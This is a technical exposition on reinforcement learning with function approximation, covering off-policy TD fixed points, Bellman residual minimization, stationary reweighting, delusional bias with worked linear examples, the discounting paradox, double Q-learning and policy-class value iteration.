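Off-policy, even an almost perfect class can have a useless fixed point. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, used two states, each followed by either one with probability 1/2, so the stationary distribution gives them equal weight. The true values are 1 and 1.05, γ is 0.99, and the class assigns w and 1.051w, so w = 1 is wrong by only 0.001. The fixed point moves with the weight on the first state:

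| Weight on the first state | TD fixed point w |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 |
| 70% | 1.31 |
| 71% | 3.7 |
| just over 71.1% | unbounded |

At the last weight, A is zero and the equation has no solution. Guaranteed convergence to the fixed point is therefore not enough, because the fixed point can be arbitrarily bad.

### Minimizing the Bellman residual

The designer can instead choose the f in F with the smallest Bellman residual (also called the Bellman error), measured by ‖f − T^π f‖_μ. For the rewarded states x and y, this means minimizing (0.8w)² + (0.2w − 1)², which gives w = 0.29. The resulting values, 0.29 and 0.59, are far below the true values of 9 and 10, but closer to them than those of the TD fixed point. Scherrer found residual minimization more accurate than the TD fixed point on these two states for every choice of rewards and discount factor.

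It also has a guarantee under any weights. The largest value error is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, and a similar bound with an extra constant holds for weighted errors. The TD fixed point has no such bound in general, and the reason is visible in an identity that Scherrer derives from Pythagoras' theorem:

‖f − T^π f‖² = ‖f − ΠT^π f‖² + ‖T^π f − ΠT^π f‖²

The TD fixed point sets the first term on the right to zero regardless of the second, which measures how far the backup lies outside the class.

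Minimizing the Bellman residual can distort values that the class can represent exactly. Suppose two states share one parameter and neither gives a reward. The first leads to a state z, and the second ends the episode. State z has its own parameter, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9 the true values are 9, 0 and 10. With equal weights, the TD fixed point assigns 4.5 to the pair and 10 to z, which is the best least-squares fit to the true values. Residual minimization assigns 3.2 to the pair and 7.1 to z, because lowering the value of z reduces the residual at the state before it. An agent that used these values to choose actions would undervalue z because two other states share a parameter.

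To see which failure is more common, Scherrer generated random chains of 2 to 30 states, with random features, weights and rewards, and computed all solutions exactly at four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. The TD fixed point was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems, but it occasionally failed so badly that residual minimization had the lower error on average. Scherrer's error bounds rarely predicted which method would be more accurate on a given problem, unless there were almost as many features as states.

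These simulations leave out the main practical objection to residual minimization, that it usually needs double sampling. To remove the variance that squaring a TD error adds, the agent has to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two TD errors. In the earlier example of a state worth 4.5 that leads to states worth 0 or 10, each TD error is −4.5 or +4.5, so the product of two independent errors averages zero, which is the correct squared Bellman error. Double sampling is possible with a simulator that can return to a state, but usually not with a log of patients or customers.

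The TD fixed point can be estimated from only one sampled next state per transition. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing LSTD to instrumental-variable regression, a method for regressions whose inputs contain noise. If the true values are linear in the features, then the expected reward equals (φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)])·θ. Regressing rewards on φ(s) − γφ(s′) by ordinary least squares gives a biased estimate of θ, because the sampled φ(s′) is a noisy stand-in for its expectation. LSTD instead multiplies the equation by φ(s), and the noise averages out because its mean is zero for any given s. The paper shows that LSTD's error shrinks as 1/√n under realizability, without Bellman completeness, as long as the data cover the features that matter for the policy's return.

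### Regression on observed returns

Monte Carlo regression uses no backups. The designer runs the policy, records the discounted return that followed each visit to a state, and fits those returns by least squares. The expected return from a state s is v(s), so with unlimited data a linear class reaches its best fit to v, which is w = 5.8 for x and y. The approximation factor is therefore 1 under the data's weighting of the states.

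Regression on returns has noisy targets and needs long trajectories. If every reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 7.1 at γ = 0.99, while the reward in a one-step TD target contributes a standard deviation of only 1. When data is limited, the lower noise of TD can outweigh its bias. Regression on returns is probably the better choice when the simulator is fast and the model class is known to be poor.

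Off-policy data make the noise much worse because the logged returns come from a different policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each return, for every action in the trajectory, by the evaluated policy's probability of that action divided by the logged policy's. Jiang and Xie illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions. The logged policy chooses at random, and the evaluated policy always takes the same action. A logged 20-step trajectory then matches the evaluated policy with a probability of about one in a million, and all other trajectories get zero weight. A moderate number of single transitions would be enough to learn the rewards of both actions. Methods based on backups can use those transitions separately, which is the main reason to accept their bias.

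### How much of the added error is avoidable

A large approximation factor might be the fault of LSTD or of the problem itself. Amortila and colleagues separated these possibilities in their 2023 work by allowing unlimited data and comparing LSTD with every possible estimator. For linear classes, the factor of LSTD under the data's weights is at most

√(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²).

Here P averages a function over the next state, and ‖ΠP‖_μ is the most that averaging and then projecting can stretch any function. It is large when states in the data lead to states that are rare or missing in the data. The number σ is the smallest singular value of A after rescaling the features, and it approaches zero when the equation is close to having no unique solution, as in Kolter's chain. For x and y at γ = 0.9, ‖ΠP‖_μ is about 1.34 and σ is about 0.08, so the bound is about 15. The actual factor is only 6.8,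 because the bound allows for functions that cannot occur as the error of a best fit.

They then proved that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. As in the merged-state example, two different processes can generate the same data if the learner sees only features. The class contains the true values of one process, so an estimator with a finite factor must return those values. It must then return the same values for the other process, where they are far from the truth. The table below gives the best achievable factors, up to constants in the first row and in the weighted result of the second. Here σ_A is the smallest singular value of A without rescaling.

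| States in the data | Error weighted by the data | Largest error over all states |
|---|---|---|
| Some may be missing | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_A |
| All present, seen only through features | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All present and identifiable | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a learner with unlimited data can build a complete table of transitions, compute v exactly and project it onto the class. This procedure needs more data as the number of states grows, which a small class is meant to avoid, but it shows that the loss comes from missing information.

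The estimator with the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99, treats each distinct feature vector as a state. It estimates average rewards and transition probabilities between feature vectors, then solves the resulting smaller process. The two states in Kolter's chain have different features, so this estimator has a factor of 1 there, while LSTD has an unbounded error. The estimator needs enough data for every distinct feature vector, which is impractical when there are many.

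### Reweighting the data

If the stationary distribution makes the fixed point safe, the designer can weight off-policy samples to imitate it. Because the stationary distribution is hard to compute, Kolter used a weaker requirement: a transition followed by a projection must not increase the norm of any function already in the class. The weights that satisfy this requirement form a convex set, and the method changes the sample weights as little as possible to move them into that set. The method's approximation factor is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ), where κ is 1 for stationary weights and grows with the distance from them. Even with κ = 1, this bound is 199 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee rules out unbounded errors but still allows large ones.

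van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, apply the idea to fitted-Q evaluation and to classes that need not be linear. They attribute its instability to a mismatch: the backup shrinks distances under the stationary weights of the policy being evaluated, but the regression uses the weights of the logged data. Their algorithm changes only the regression.

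1. Estimate the ratio d(s, a) between how often the evaluated policy visits each state–action pair in the long run and how often the pair occurs in the data.
2. Start with any function Q₀ in the class.
3. For each logged transition, compute the usual target r + γQ_k(s′, π), where Q_k(s′, π) is the average of Q_k over the actions that π takes at s′.
4. Fit Q_{k+1} to these targets by least squares, multiplying each squared error by d(s, a), and return to step 3.

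The ratio d in the first step must satisfy a balance condition. In the long run, the policy enters each state–action pair as often as it leaves it, so the average of d(s, a)(g(s, a) − g(s′, a′)) over the data must be zero for every function g, with a′ drawn from π. Estimators typically choose d to minimize the largest violation of this condition over all g in a second function class.

The stationary distribution over x and y puts all its weight on y. With this weighting, the multiplier for w drops from 1.08 to γ = 0.9, so fitted-Q evaluation converges. With rewards of 0 and 1, the four ways of fitting the two states compare as follows.

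| Method | Value of x | Value of y | Root mean square error, equal weights | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 10 | 0 | |
| Regression on returns | 5.8 | 11.6 | 2.5 | long trajectories of the policy |
| TD fixed point, equal weights | −5 | −10 | 17.3 | single transitions |
| Bellman residual | 0.29 | 0.59 | 9.1 | two next states per sample if transitions are random |
| TD fixed point, stationary weights | 5 | 10 | 2.8 | single transitions and the ratio d |

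The theory assumes that a stationary distribution exists and that the data cover every state–action pair to which it gives weight. The class must be convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Linear classes are convex, but neural networks with adjustable hidden layers generally are not, so the theorem does not apply to them even though the algorithm can use them. The analysis also assumes that the values and weights are bounded and that the ratio comes from separate data.

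Under these conditions, the weighted procedure has a unique fixed point whose error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best function in the class, measured with stationary weights. For linear classes, the argument with squares lowers this to 1/√(1 − γ²). After K rounds, the distance from the fixed point is at most

γ^K × (initial distance) + C/(1 − γ) × (sampling error + error from the weights),

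where C is a constant. Bellman completeness does not appear among the assumptions. If it does hold, the choice of weights makes no difference, because every target already lies in the class. If it nearly holds, errors in the weights do less harm.

When the class is far from complete, the weights can need to be very accurate. Van der Laan and Kallus show that if the estimated weights are within a fraction ε of the true ones, a backup multiplies distances by at most γ√((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). This factor stays below 1 for ε up to about 10% at γ = 0.9, but only up to about 1% at γ = 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less accurate weights may still help.

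Stationary weighting also gives no weight to states that the policy visits only at the beginning. If every episode starts in x, the estimated return is therefore 5 instead of 9. Discounted occupancy instead counts visits from the start state and multiplies a visit k steps later by γ^k. At γ = 0.9 it gives x a tenth of the weight, and the estimate for x rises to 6.4. Fitted-Q evaluation remains stable with these weights, because no state is more than 1/γ times as common among the next states as it is under the occupancy weights. Each round therefore multiplies distances by at most √γ, or 0.95 in this case. As γ approaches 1, the occupancy weights usually approach the stationary ones.

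Van der Laan and Kallus tested both methods on random decision processes with 100 states and four actions, using a five-parameter linear class that contained the true Q-function but was not complete. Ordinary fitted-Q evaluation diverged exponentially for discount factors above about 0.92, while the weighted version remained stable up to 0.99. At lower discount factors the ordinary version was sometimes slightly more accurate, because large weights on rare transitions increase the weighted version's variance.

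These runs used the exact ratio d, which is unknown in real applications. Another experiment estimated the ratio and still avoided divergence, but it had so few states that the ratio could be stored in a table. With neural networks, estimating the ratio is itself a difficult learning problem, and the most flexible estimators can be unstable when the data barely cover the states the policy visits.

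## Checking whether value updates assume a policy the model cannot express

When an agent searches for the best policy instead of evaluating a fixed one, it picks the next action in each backup by taking a max, separately for every transition. Delusional bias arises when no admissible policy can make all the choices behind a backed-up value.

Lu and colleagues count the action whose value the agent is updating as one of these choices. If a backup for action a at state s uses the value of a′ at the next state s′, some admissible policy must take a at s, take a′ at s′, and make any later choices on which the value of a′ depends.

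In the two merged states from the first example, the agent can take a reward of 3, or decline and receive 0 in the first state and 10 in the second. Suppose that it stores exact values in a table but must act the same way in both states, and that an earlier state leads to each with equal probability. Taking the max in each state gives 3 and 10, so the backup without discounting is 6.5, but no policy available to the agent earns more than 5 on average. The restriction on the policy causes this error by itself, since the example has no noise and the values are not approximated.

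*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the word "delusion" differently, to describe a sequence model that incorrectly treats its own actions as evidence about the task.

### The linear feasibility test

In a linear class, f_θ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), and the greedy policy takes a at s if

θ·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b.

A set of action choices therefore corresponds to a set of linear inequalities in θ. A linear program either finds a θ that satisfies them all or proves that none exists. Multiplying θ by a positive number leaves the greedy policy unchanged, so the program can require each difference to be at least 1, which avoids strict inequalities.

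If one function produces all the targets in a batch, the maximizing actions all come from that function's greedy policy, so they are compatible with each other. Conflicts can still arise between the action being updated and the maximizing action in the next state. The maximizing actions under successive versions of the function can also conflict, and the current estimates still contain the results of earlier backups.

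Testing choices in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three choices in different states require θ₁ > 0, θ₂ > 0 and θ₁ + θ₂ < 0. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot.

Lu and colleagues note that the test is NP-hard for neural networks, so no efficient general method is known. A designer can still search for parameters that reproduce all the choices. Finding them proves that the choices are compatible, but failing to find them doesn't prove that the choices are incompatible. It is also unclear how far back in training the test should go. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) warn that early action choices rest on inaccurate values, so requiring consistency with all of them may be too strict.

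### Four states and two features

Lu and colleagues show the harm in an example with four states, two actions and two features. Episodes start in s1, and rewards are not discounted.

| State | a1 leads to | Features of a1 | a2 leads to | Features of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | reward 0.3, then s4 with probability 0.1, otherwise the end | (0, 1) | s2 | (0.8, 0) |
| s2 | the end | (0, 0) | s3 | (0.8, 0) |
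| s3 | the end | (0, 0) | s4 | (−1, 0) |
| s4 | the end | (0, 1) | reward 2, then the end | (−1, 0) |

The best unrestricted policy takes a2 everywhere and earns 2. It is not admissible, because taking a2 at s2 requires 0.8θ₁ > 0 and taking it at s3 requires −θ₁ > 0. The best admissible policy, produced by θ = (−2, 0.5), takes a1 at s1 and a2 at s4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

The agent collects data with an ε-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.5, the actions are equally likely in every state. The agent takes a2 at s1 in half of all episodes, at s2 in a quarter and at s3 in an eighth. It reaches s4 in 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175 of episodes and takes each action there in half of those episodes.

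With shrinking step sizes, Q-learning can converge only where the expected updates sum to zero. Suppose θ₁ is negative and the greedy action at s4 is a1. The following updates then affect θ.

| State and action | Frequency per episode | Target | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a1 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.1θ₂ | 0.3 − 0.9θ₂ |
| s4, a1 | 0.0875 | 0 | −θ₂ |
| s1, a2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8θ₁ |
| s2, a2 | 0.25 | −θ₁ | −1.8θ₁ |
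| s3, a2 | 0.125 | θ₂ | θ₁ + θ₂ |
| s4, a2 | 0.0875 | 2 | 2 + θ₁ |

Multiplying each error by its frequency and feature, then adding, gives one equation for each parameter:

0.15 − 0.5375θ₂ = 0

−0.8925θ₁ − 0.125θ₂ − 0.175 = 0

The solution is θ ≈ (−0.235, 0.279). At s4, the value of a1 is 0.279 and the value of a2 is 0.235, so the greedy action is a1, as assumed. The policy takes a1 at both s1 and s4 and earns 0.3. Lu and colleagues confirmed by simulation that Q-learning started at θ = (0, 0) converges to this point.

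The best admissible policy would need a fixed point at which a2 is greedy at s4. Solving the equations under that assumption gives θ ≈ (−0.228, 0.275), where a1 still has the higher value, so no such fixed point exists. (The appendix to the paper prints (−0.114, 0.861) here, which is the solution when both rewards are 1. Its own formulas give the values above, and the conclusion is the same.)

The conflict is in the backup for a2 at s2. Its target uses the value of a2 at s3, which is high only if θ₁ is negative. Raising the value of a2 at s2 towards this target increases θ₁, which lowers the value of a2 at both s3 and s4. If the target instead uses a1 at s3, the only action compatible with a2 at s2, the TD error shrinks from −1.8θ₁ to −0.8θ₁. Q-learning then settles at (−0.308, 0.282), where a2 is greedy at s4 and the policy earns 0.5.

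| Updates | Fixed point θ | Value of a1 at s4 | Value of a2 at s4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | (−0.235, 0.279) | 0.279 | 0.235 | 0.3 |
| One backup replaced | (−0.308, 0.282) | 0.282 | 0.308 | 0.5 |

The replacement fixes the policy but hardly improves the value estimates. Taking a2 at s4 earns a reward of 2, but its corrected estimate is only 0.308 because other actions share the same parameter.

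Comparing predicted and actual returns would not reveal the problem here, because ordinary Q-learning predicts 0.279 from the start state and earns 0.3. The order of the data can make the error much more visible. Suppose the agent fully fits one batch of transitions from each state, in the order s4, s3, s2, s1. The first two batches set θ₁ to −2, so a2 at s3 has a value of 2. Fitting that value at s2 moves θ₁ to 2.5, and the last batch copies the value of 2 to a2 at s1. The agent now predicts a return of 2, but its greedy policy takes a2 at s1 and s2, then a1 at s3, and earns nothing.

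### The same conflict without backups

The inconsistent target in the example is a correct Q-value in the ordinary sense, because an agent that takes a2 once at s2 and then follows the best admissible policy does earn 2. But no admissible policy itself takes a2 at s2 and then earns 2, and the fitted value still favors a2 when the greedy policy selects an action there.

Accurate targets therefore might not help. Suppose the agent follows the best admissible policy after its first action and fits that policy's true Q-values by least squares, with the same weights as before. The fit gives θ ≈ (−0.036, 0.426), and the greedy policy for this θ takes a1 at s4 and earns 0.3. One round of evaluation and greedy improvement has turned the best admissible policy into a worse one. If the target for a2 at s2 is instead 0, as it is for any admissible policy that takes a2 there, the fit becomes (−0.614,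 0.426) and the greedy policy is still the best admissible one.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes delusional bias as closely related to a general problem with alternating between policy evaluation and greedy improvement. It finds that this alternation can fail even when the values come from complete observed returns and the model class can express an optimal policy. Removing bootstrapping from the evaluation step therefore does not always prevent this kind of failure.

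### Divergence and cycling

Inconsistent backups can also make the parameters grow without limit. Lu and colleagues use two states in which action a1 always leads to s1 and a2 always leads to s2. All rewards are zero. The class has one parameter, and apart from a common scaling factor the values are:

| State | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | slightly more than θ | θ |
| s2 | θ | 3θ |

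The greedy policy stays in the current state if θ is positive and always switches if θ is negative. No admissible policy moves from s1 to s2 and then stays there, but the backup for a2 at s1 assumes this when θ is positive. At γ = 0.99, the TD error for that backup is 3 × 0.99θ − θ = 1.97θ, while the other three errors are between −0.03θ and −0.01θ.

The agent switches with probability ε. Weighting each error by its frequency and feature gives an expected update proportional to

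[γ(5 − 3ε) − (5 − 4ε)]θ.

A positive θ therefore grows without bound if γ > (5 − 4ε)/(5 − 3ε), which is about 0.979 at ε = 0.1. If the target after a switch to s2 uses a1, the action that a switching policy would take next, the bracket becomes −(1 − γ)(5 − 4ε). This is always negative, so θ shrinks to zero and the values become exact.

There are two ways to stop the divergence. One is to remove the inconsistent choice. The other is to compute the target from the action the agent actually takes next, including exploratory actions. θ then also shrinks, because the policy being evaluated is the one that generates the data. The example thus combines delusion with off-policy learning. Delusion cannot explain every case of divergence, since the earlier pair x and y diverges with only one action per state. A reviewer of the paper by Lu and colleagues asked which classical counterexamples delusion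 explains and, after their reply, encouraged them to compile a list.

Recent theory also limits how far the example generalizes. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) proves that the parameters of linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent collects data with a suitably smoothed version of an ε-greedy policy. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) adds a rate at which the parameters approach a bounded set. Neither result assumes Bellman completeness, but the second requires ε to be small enough.

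The two-state example fits this pattern. At γ = 0.99 it diverges only if ε is above about 0.049, and at γ = 0.9 only if ε is above 0.38. But the policy can still be wrong when the parameters stay bounded, as in the four-state example, where they converge.

If the step size does not shrink, two conflicting updates can undo each other forever. Lu and colleagues give an example in which taking action a2 in state s1 leads to state s2, and taking a2 again there earns a reward and ends the episode. A single parameter c determines the value of a2 in both states, with a positive sign at s1 and a negative sign at s2, while the value of a1 is always zero. They scale the features so that each update moves the estimated value all the way to its target.

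If the reward is scaled to 1, an update at s2 sets c to −1. The value of a2 at s2 is then 1, and an update at s1 copies this value and sets c to 1. The greedy policy flips each time. A consistent target for a2 at s1 would be 0, because a policy that takes a2 there must take a1 at s2. With that target, c would alternate between −1 and 0. Delusion widens the oscillation and makes c change sign, but c would still oscillate without it.

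Oscillation in a training run is weak evidence of delusional bias. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, trained a linear variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The model class contained Q∗, and every run started from the same parameters, whose greedy policy was optimal. One run returned to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third oscillated between two worse policies. Because the class could express the optimal policy, limits on which policies it can express cannot fully explain these results.

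### The discounting paradox

A designer would normally train with the discount factor that defines the task. Lu and colleagues found that a different one can produce a better policy even by the task's own measure, and they call this the discounting paradox. In their example, every episode has two steps:

| First action, at s1 | Reward | Next state | Reward for a1 there | Reward for a2 there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
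| a1 | 0.9 | s2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| a2 | 1 | s2′ | 1 | 1 |

The model class estimates the value of each state-action pair as θ₁x + θ₂y + θ₃. The state feature x is 2 for s1, 1 for s2 and 0 for s2′, and the action feature y is −1 for a1 and 1 for a2. The greedy action therefore depends only on the sign of θ₂ and is the same in every state. Without discounting, always taking a2 gives a return of 2, and always taking a1 gives 1.9. The best unrestricted policy takes a1 and then a2, which gives 2.1.

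With ε = 0.1, training at γ = 0 gives θ₂ ≈ 0.03, so the agent always takes a2. Training at γ = 1 gives θ₂ ≈ −0.128, so the agent always takes a1 and earns less, even though the task's own discount factor is 1. In a longer variant of the example, the policy trained at γ = 1 can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what the policy trained at γ = 0 earns. The paradox can also occur in reverse, where training with a larger γ produces a better policy for a task whose own γ is small.

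The reviewer did not see a direct link between this paradox and delusional bias, objected that the example mixes a discounted problem with an undiscounted one, and asked for a case with both discount factors below 1. The same example works when the task's discount factor is 0.9. Training at γ = 0.1 still yields a2 everywhere, which earns 1.9, and training at γ = 0.9 still yields a1, which earns 1.8. In the updated review, the reviewer wrote that the authors' discounting example had helped.

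Lu and colleagues explain the paradox through the max in the target. Taking a1 first is right if the agent can follow it with a2, but no admissible policy does so. A smaller γ gives the max less weight in the target, and γ = 0 removes it. This explanation is accurate if the agent keeps exact values in a table and only its policy is restricted. At s1, the table would hold 2.1 for a1 and 2 for a2. Choosing the higher value commits the agent to a1 everywhere, which earns 1.9.

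It fits the linear example less well. At the γ = 1 solution θ₂ is negative, so the max at s2 picks a1, which is consistent with a1 at s1. The only inconsistent backup is the one for a2 at s1, which assumes a1 at s2′. Replacing that choice with a2 moves θ₂ from −0.128 to −0.246, so the agent still takes a1 everywhere.

The value of s2′ is a larger source of error. Its best estimate is 0.39, although either action there yields 1. Most of the data come from s1 and s2, where the best estimates are about 2 and 1.2, and a class that is linear in the state feature extends this decline to s2′. This makes taking a2 at s1 look worse than it is. Removing the inconsistent choice from ordinary Q-learning does not remove the paradox, so the reviewer's doubt is justified for this example.

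Lu and colleagues also looked for the paradox in four Atari games. They trained DQN with nine discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99, which correspond to effective horizons 1/(1 − γ) of 20 to 100 steps. They evaluated each policy under the same nine discount factors, and also under 0.995 and 1, averaging over five training runs. In each game, the agent trained with the discount factor used for evaluation did not always score best.

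| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | Training at 0.95 and 0.967 gave the best policies for a range of evaluation discounts, and 0.99 gave the worst |
| Space Invaders | The policy trained at 0.967 scored about 30% more than the one trained at 0.989, without discounting |
| Q*bert | Training at 0.975 was best for evaluation discounts below 0.995, and 0.986 was best without discounting |

Q*bert also showed the reverse effect, since the policy trained at 0.975 also did best under smaller evaluation discounts. The sweep supports tuning the training discount, but it does not show what caused the differences. Lu and colleagues did not measure how many backups were inconsistent. A smaller discount also limits the noise in the targets and the accumulation of ordinary errors over long chains of backups, so it could help an agent that has no delusional bias.

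### Maximization bias and double Q-learning

Maximization bias is the upward bias that comes from taking the max over inaccurate action-value estimates. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt traced poor performance in some random environments to this bias. The estimation errors in those environments come from noise in limited samples.

Noise is the classic cause, but any error can have the same effect. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider a state in which all m actions have the same true value V. If the estimates are correct on average across the actions but have a mean squared error C, then

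max_a Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

If two actions have equal true values and their estimates have errors of +1 and −1, the maximum is too high by 1. "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" also fitted polynomials to noise-free true values for ten actions, using a different set of sampled states for each action. The largest estimate exceeded the true value almost everywhere, both when the polynomials were too inflexible to fit the samples and when they fitted them exactly. A limited model class can cause maximization bias as well as delusional bias.

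Double Q-learning maintains two functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different transitions. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γQ₂(s′, argmax_a′ Q₁(s′, a′)),

and the roles are reversed when it updates Q₂. If the errors of the two functions are independent, an action that Q₁ overestimates is no more likely to be overestimated by Q₂.

Double DQN, the common deep-learning version of Double Q-learning, uses a delayed copy of the trained network as its second value function. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) points out that the copy's errors are still correlated with the original's, so some overestimation remains. Their version, which trains both functions, overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games.

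Neither version addresses delusional bias. In the four-state example, a second function can give a fairer value for a2 at s3, but the target still assumes that an agent that took a2 at s2 can take a2 again at s3. If both functions start with the same parameters, their expected updates are equal, and they follow the same path as Q-learning to (−0.235, 0.279). More data would bring the two functions closer to this path but wouldn't change where it ends.

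Lu and colleagues also solved the double Q-learning equations for the discounting example and found no fixed points other than those of ordinary Q-learning. Rewards and transitions in that example are deterministic, so sampling noise cannot explain the result. Reducing overestimation therefore does not show that a method has removed inconsistent choices.

### How common is the harm?

Every class of limited capacity rules out some combinations of actions. With two actions, an admissible policy's choice in each state depends on whether f gives a1 a higher value than a2. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of the class as the size of the largest set of states for which it can produce every combination of these choices. If the VC dimension is d, any set of d + 1 states has at least one combination of actions that no admissible policy takes.

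For a linear class, d is at most the number of features. For a network of rectified linear units with W weights and L layers, d grows no faster than WL log W. Because d is finite for any fixed architecture, a problem with enough states always has infeasible choices. This argument doesn't apply to a table, because its capacity grows with the number of states.

The model class can exclude the vast majority of policies. With 100 states, two actions and ten features, the bound that Lu and colleagues use allows at most about 2 × 10¹³ admissible policies, out of about 10³⁰ deterministic ones. But most of the excluded policies may be bad ones whose actions no backup would ever combine. An infeasible combination of actions does harm only if the max in a backup includes it, the agent updates the affected values often enough, and the resulting parameter change alters the greedy policy.

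Changing only the reward for a1 at s1 in the four-state example shows how much this last condition matters. The features, the transitions and the inconsistent backup stay the same.

| Reward for a1 at s1 | Ordinary Q-learning | Inconsistent backup replaced |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.245 | best admissible policy | best admissible policy |
| 0.245 to 0.33 | worse policy | best admissible policy |
| above 0.33 | worse policy | worse policy |

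The inconsistent choice determines the outcome only when the reward is in the middle range, which includes the original value of 0.3. Below that range, the conflict does not harm the policy. Above it, the shared parameters favour a1 at s4 even without the conflict. A feasibility test can prove that the backups assume a policy the model cannot express, but the designer has to replace those backups and retrain to find out whether they affect the outcome.

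Evidence from larger problems is indirect. *ConQUR* adds a penalty for inconsistent action choices and a search over alternative choices. Su and colleagues take the improvements on Atari games as evidence that delusion occurs in practice. But the penalty might also help by making the greedy policy more stable during training, so higher scores alone do not prove that inconsistent backups had been hurting performance.

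*PC-PG* (2020) proposes a method that optimizes the policy directly. It claims that delusional bias causes bootstrapping methods to fail when the features are adequate in only part of the environment. For its constructed example, however, it argues only that there is no reason to expect a guarantee for value-based methods, and does not show that they fail.

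## Computing exact values for the policies a model can express

An ordinary backup keeps only the highest value at the next state. If the action that gives that value later turns out to be incompatible with an earlier one, the algorithm has no other value to use. Lu and colleagues avoid this by storing several values for each state–action pair, together with the parameters for which each value holds. Their algorithm for a known environment, policy-class value iteration (PCVI), computes the exact values of all admissible policies at once and chooses among them only at the end.

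### Values with conditions attached

Let [s ↦ a] stand for the set of parameters θ whose greedy policy takes action a in state s. If two actions tie, the policy takes the lower-numbered action. An information set is a set of parameters, defined by constraints on which actions the policy takes, under which a stored Q-value is justified. For example, [s3 ↦ a2] ∩ [s4 ↦ a1] contains every θ whose greedy policy takes a2 in s3 and a1 in s4.

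PCVI arranges its information sets in partitions of the parameter space Θ. The cells of a partition do not overlap and together cover Θ. A partition function h assigns a number to each cell, so it gives every θ exactly one value.

A backup has to average over next states, and each next state has its own partition. The intersection sum ⊕ combines two partition functions by adding the values of every pair of cells that overlap:

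(h₁ ⊕ h₂)(X₁ ∩ X₂) = h₁(X₁) + h₂(X₂), whenever X₁ ∩ X₂ is not empty

The two merged states from the first example show what this does. The agent must either take 3 in both states or decline in both and receive 0 or 10, so Θ has two cells, "take" and "decline". If an earlier state leads to each merged state with probability 1/2, the backup adds half of each value:

| | Take | Decline |
|---|---|---|
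| Half the value of the first state | 1.5 | 0 |
| Half the value of the second state | 1.5 | 5 |
| Intersection sum | 3 | 5 |

Taking a separate max in each state would give an unattainable total of 6.5. The intersection sum never forms this total, because no θ is in both "take" and "decline".

PCVI calls a procedure named Witness to check whether an intersection is empty. Given a list of states and required actions, Witness returns a θ whose greedy policy takes the required action in every listed state, or reports that none exists. For a linear class, Witness is the linear programming feasibility test.

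### The steps of PCVI

The algorithm keeps two tables for each state s and action a. Q[sa] is a partition function over all of Θ. For each θ, it gives the value of taking a at s and following π_θ afterwards, even if π_θ would take a different action at s. ConQ[sa], short for "consistent Q", keeps only the parameters whose policy takes a at s. Joining the ConQ tables of all actions gives ConQ[s], which covers all of Θ and holds the value of each π_θ from s onwards.

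All values start at zero. PCVI then sweeps through the states and actions, and for each pair it does the following:

1. Compute Q[sa] ← R(s, a) + γ ⊕_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ConQ[s′], where ⊕_s′ is the intersection sum over all next states.
2. Intersect every cell of Q[sa] with [s ↦ a] and drop the empty results. The remaining cells and their values become ConQ[sa].
3. Rejoin the ConQ tables of all actions at s into ConQ[s].

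When the cells and values stop changing, PCVI takes its only max, choosing the cell with the highest value in ConQ[s₀], where s₀ is the start state. It then calls Witness to find a θ in that cell.

Taking the max earlier would be unsafe because a cell with a low value may be the only one compatible with the actions that lead to it. The best admissible policy can also depend on where the agent starts. An agent should take the 3 if it always starts in the first merged state, but decline it if it always starts in the second. If the start state is random, PCVI needs one more intersection sum, weighted by the start probabilities, before the max.

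### The four-state example

In the four-state example, the only rewards are 2 for taking a2 at s4 and 0.3 for taking a1 at s1. Taking a1 at s1 also leads to s4 with probability 0.1. Lu and colleagues run PCVI on this example from s4 back to s1, so one sweep is enough.

ConQ[s4] has two cells, worth 0 for [s4 ↦ a1] and 2 for [s4 ↦ a2]. At s3, a1 is worth 0 and a2 leads to s4, which gives three cells. The backup for a2 at s2 copies these three cells into Q[s2a2], and PCVI then intersects them with [s2 ↦ a2]:

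| Cell of Q[s2a2] | Value | Intersection with [s2 ↦ a2] |
|---|---|---|
| [s3 ↦ a1] | 0 | kept |
| [s3 ↦ a2] ∩ [s4 ↦ a1] | 0 | empty, pruned |
| [s3 ↦ a2] ∩ [s4 ↦ a2] | 2 | empty, pruned |

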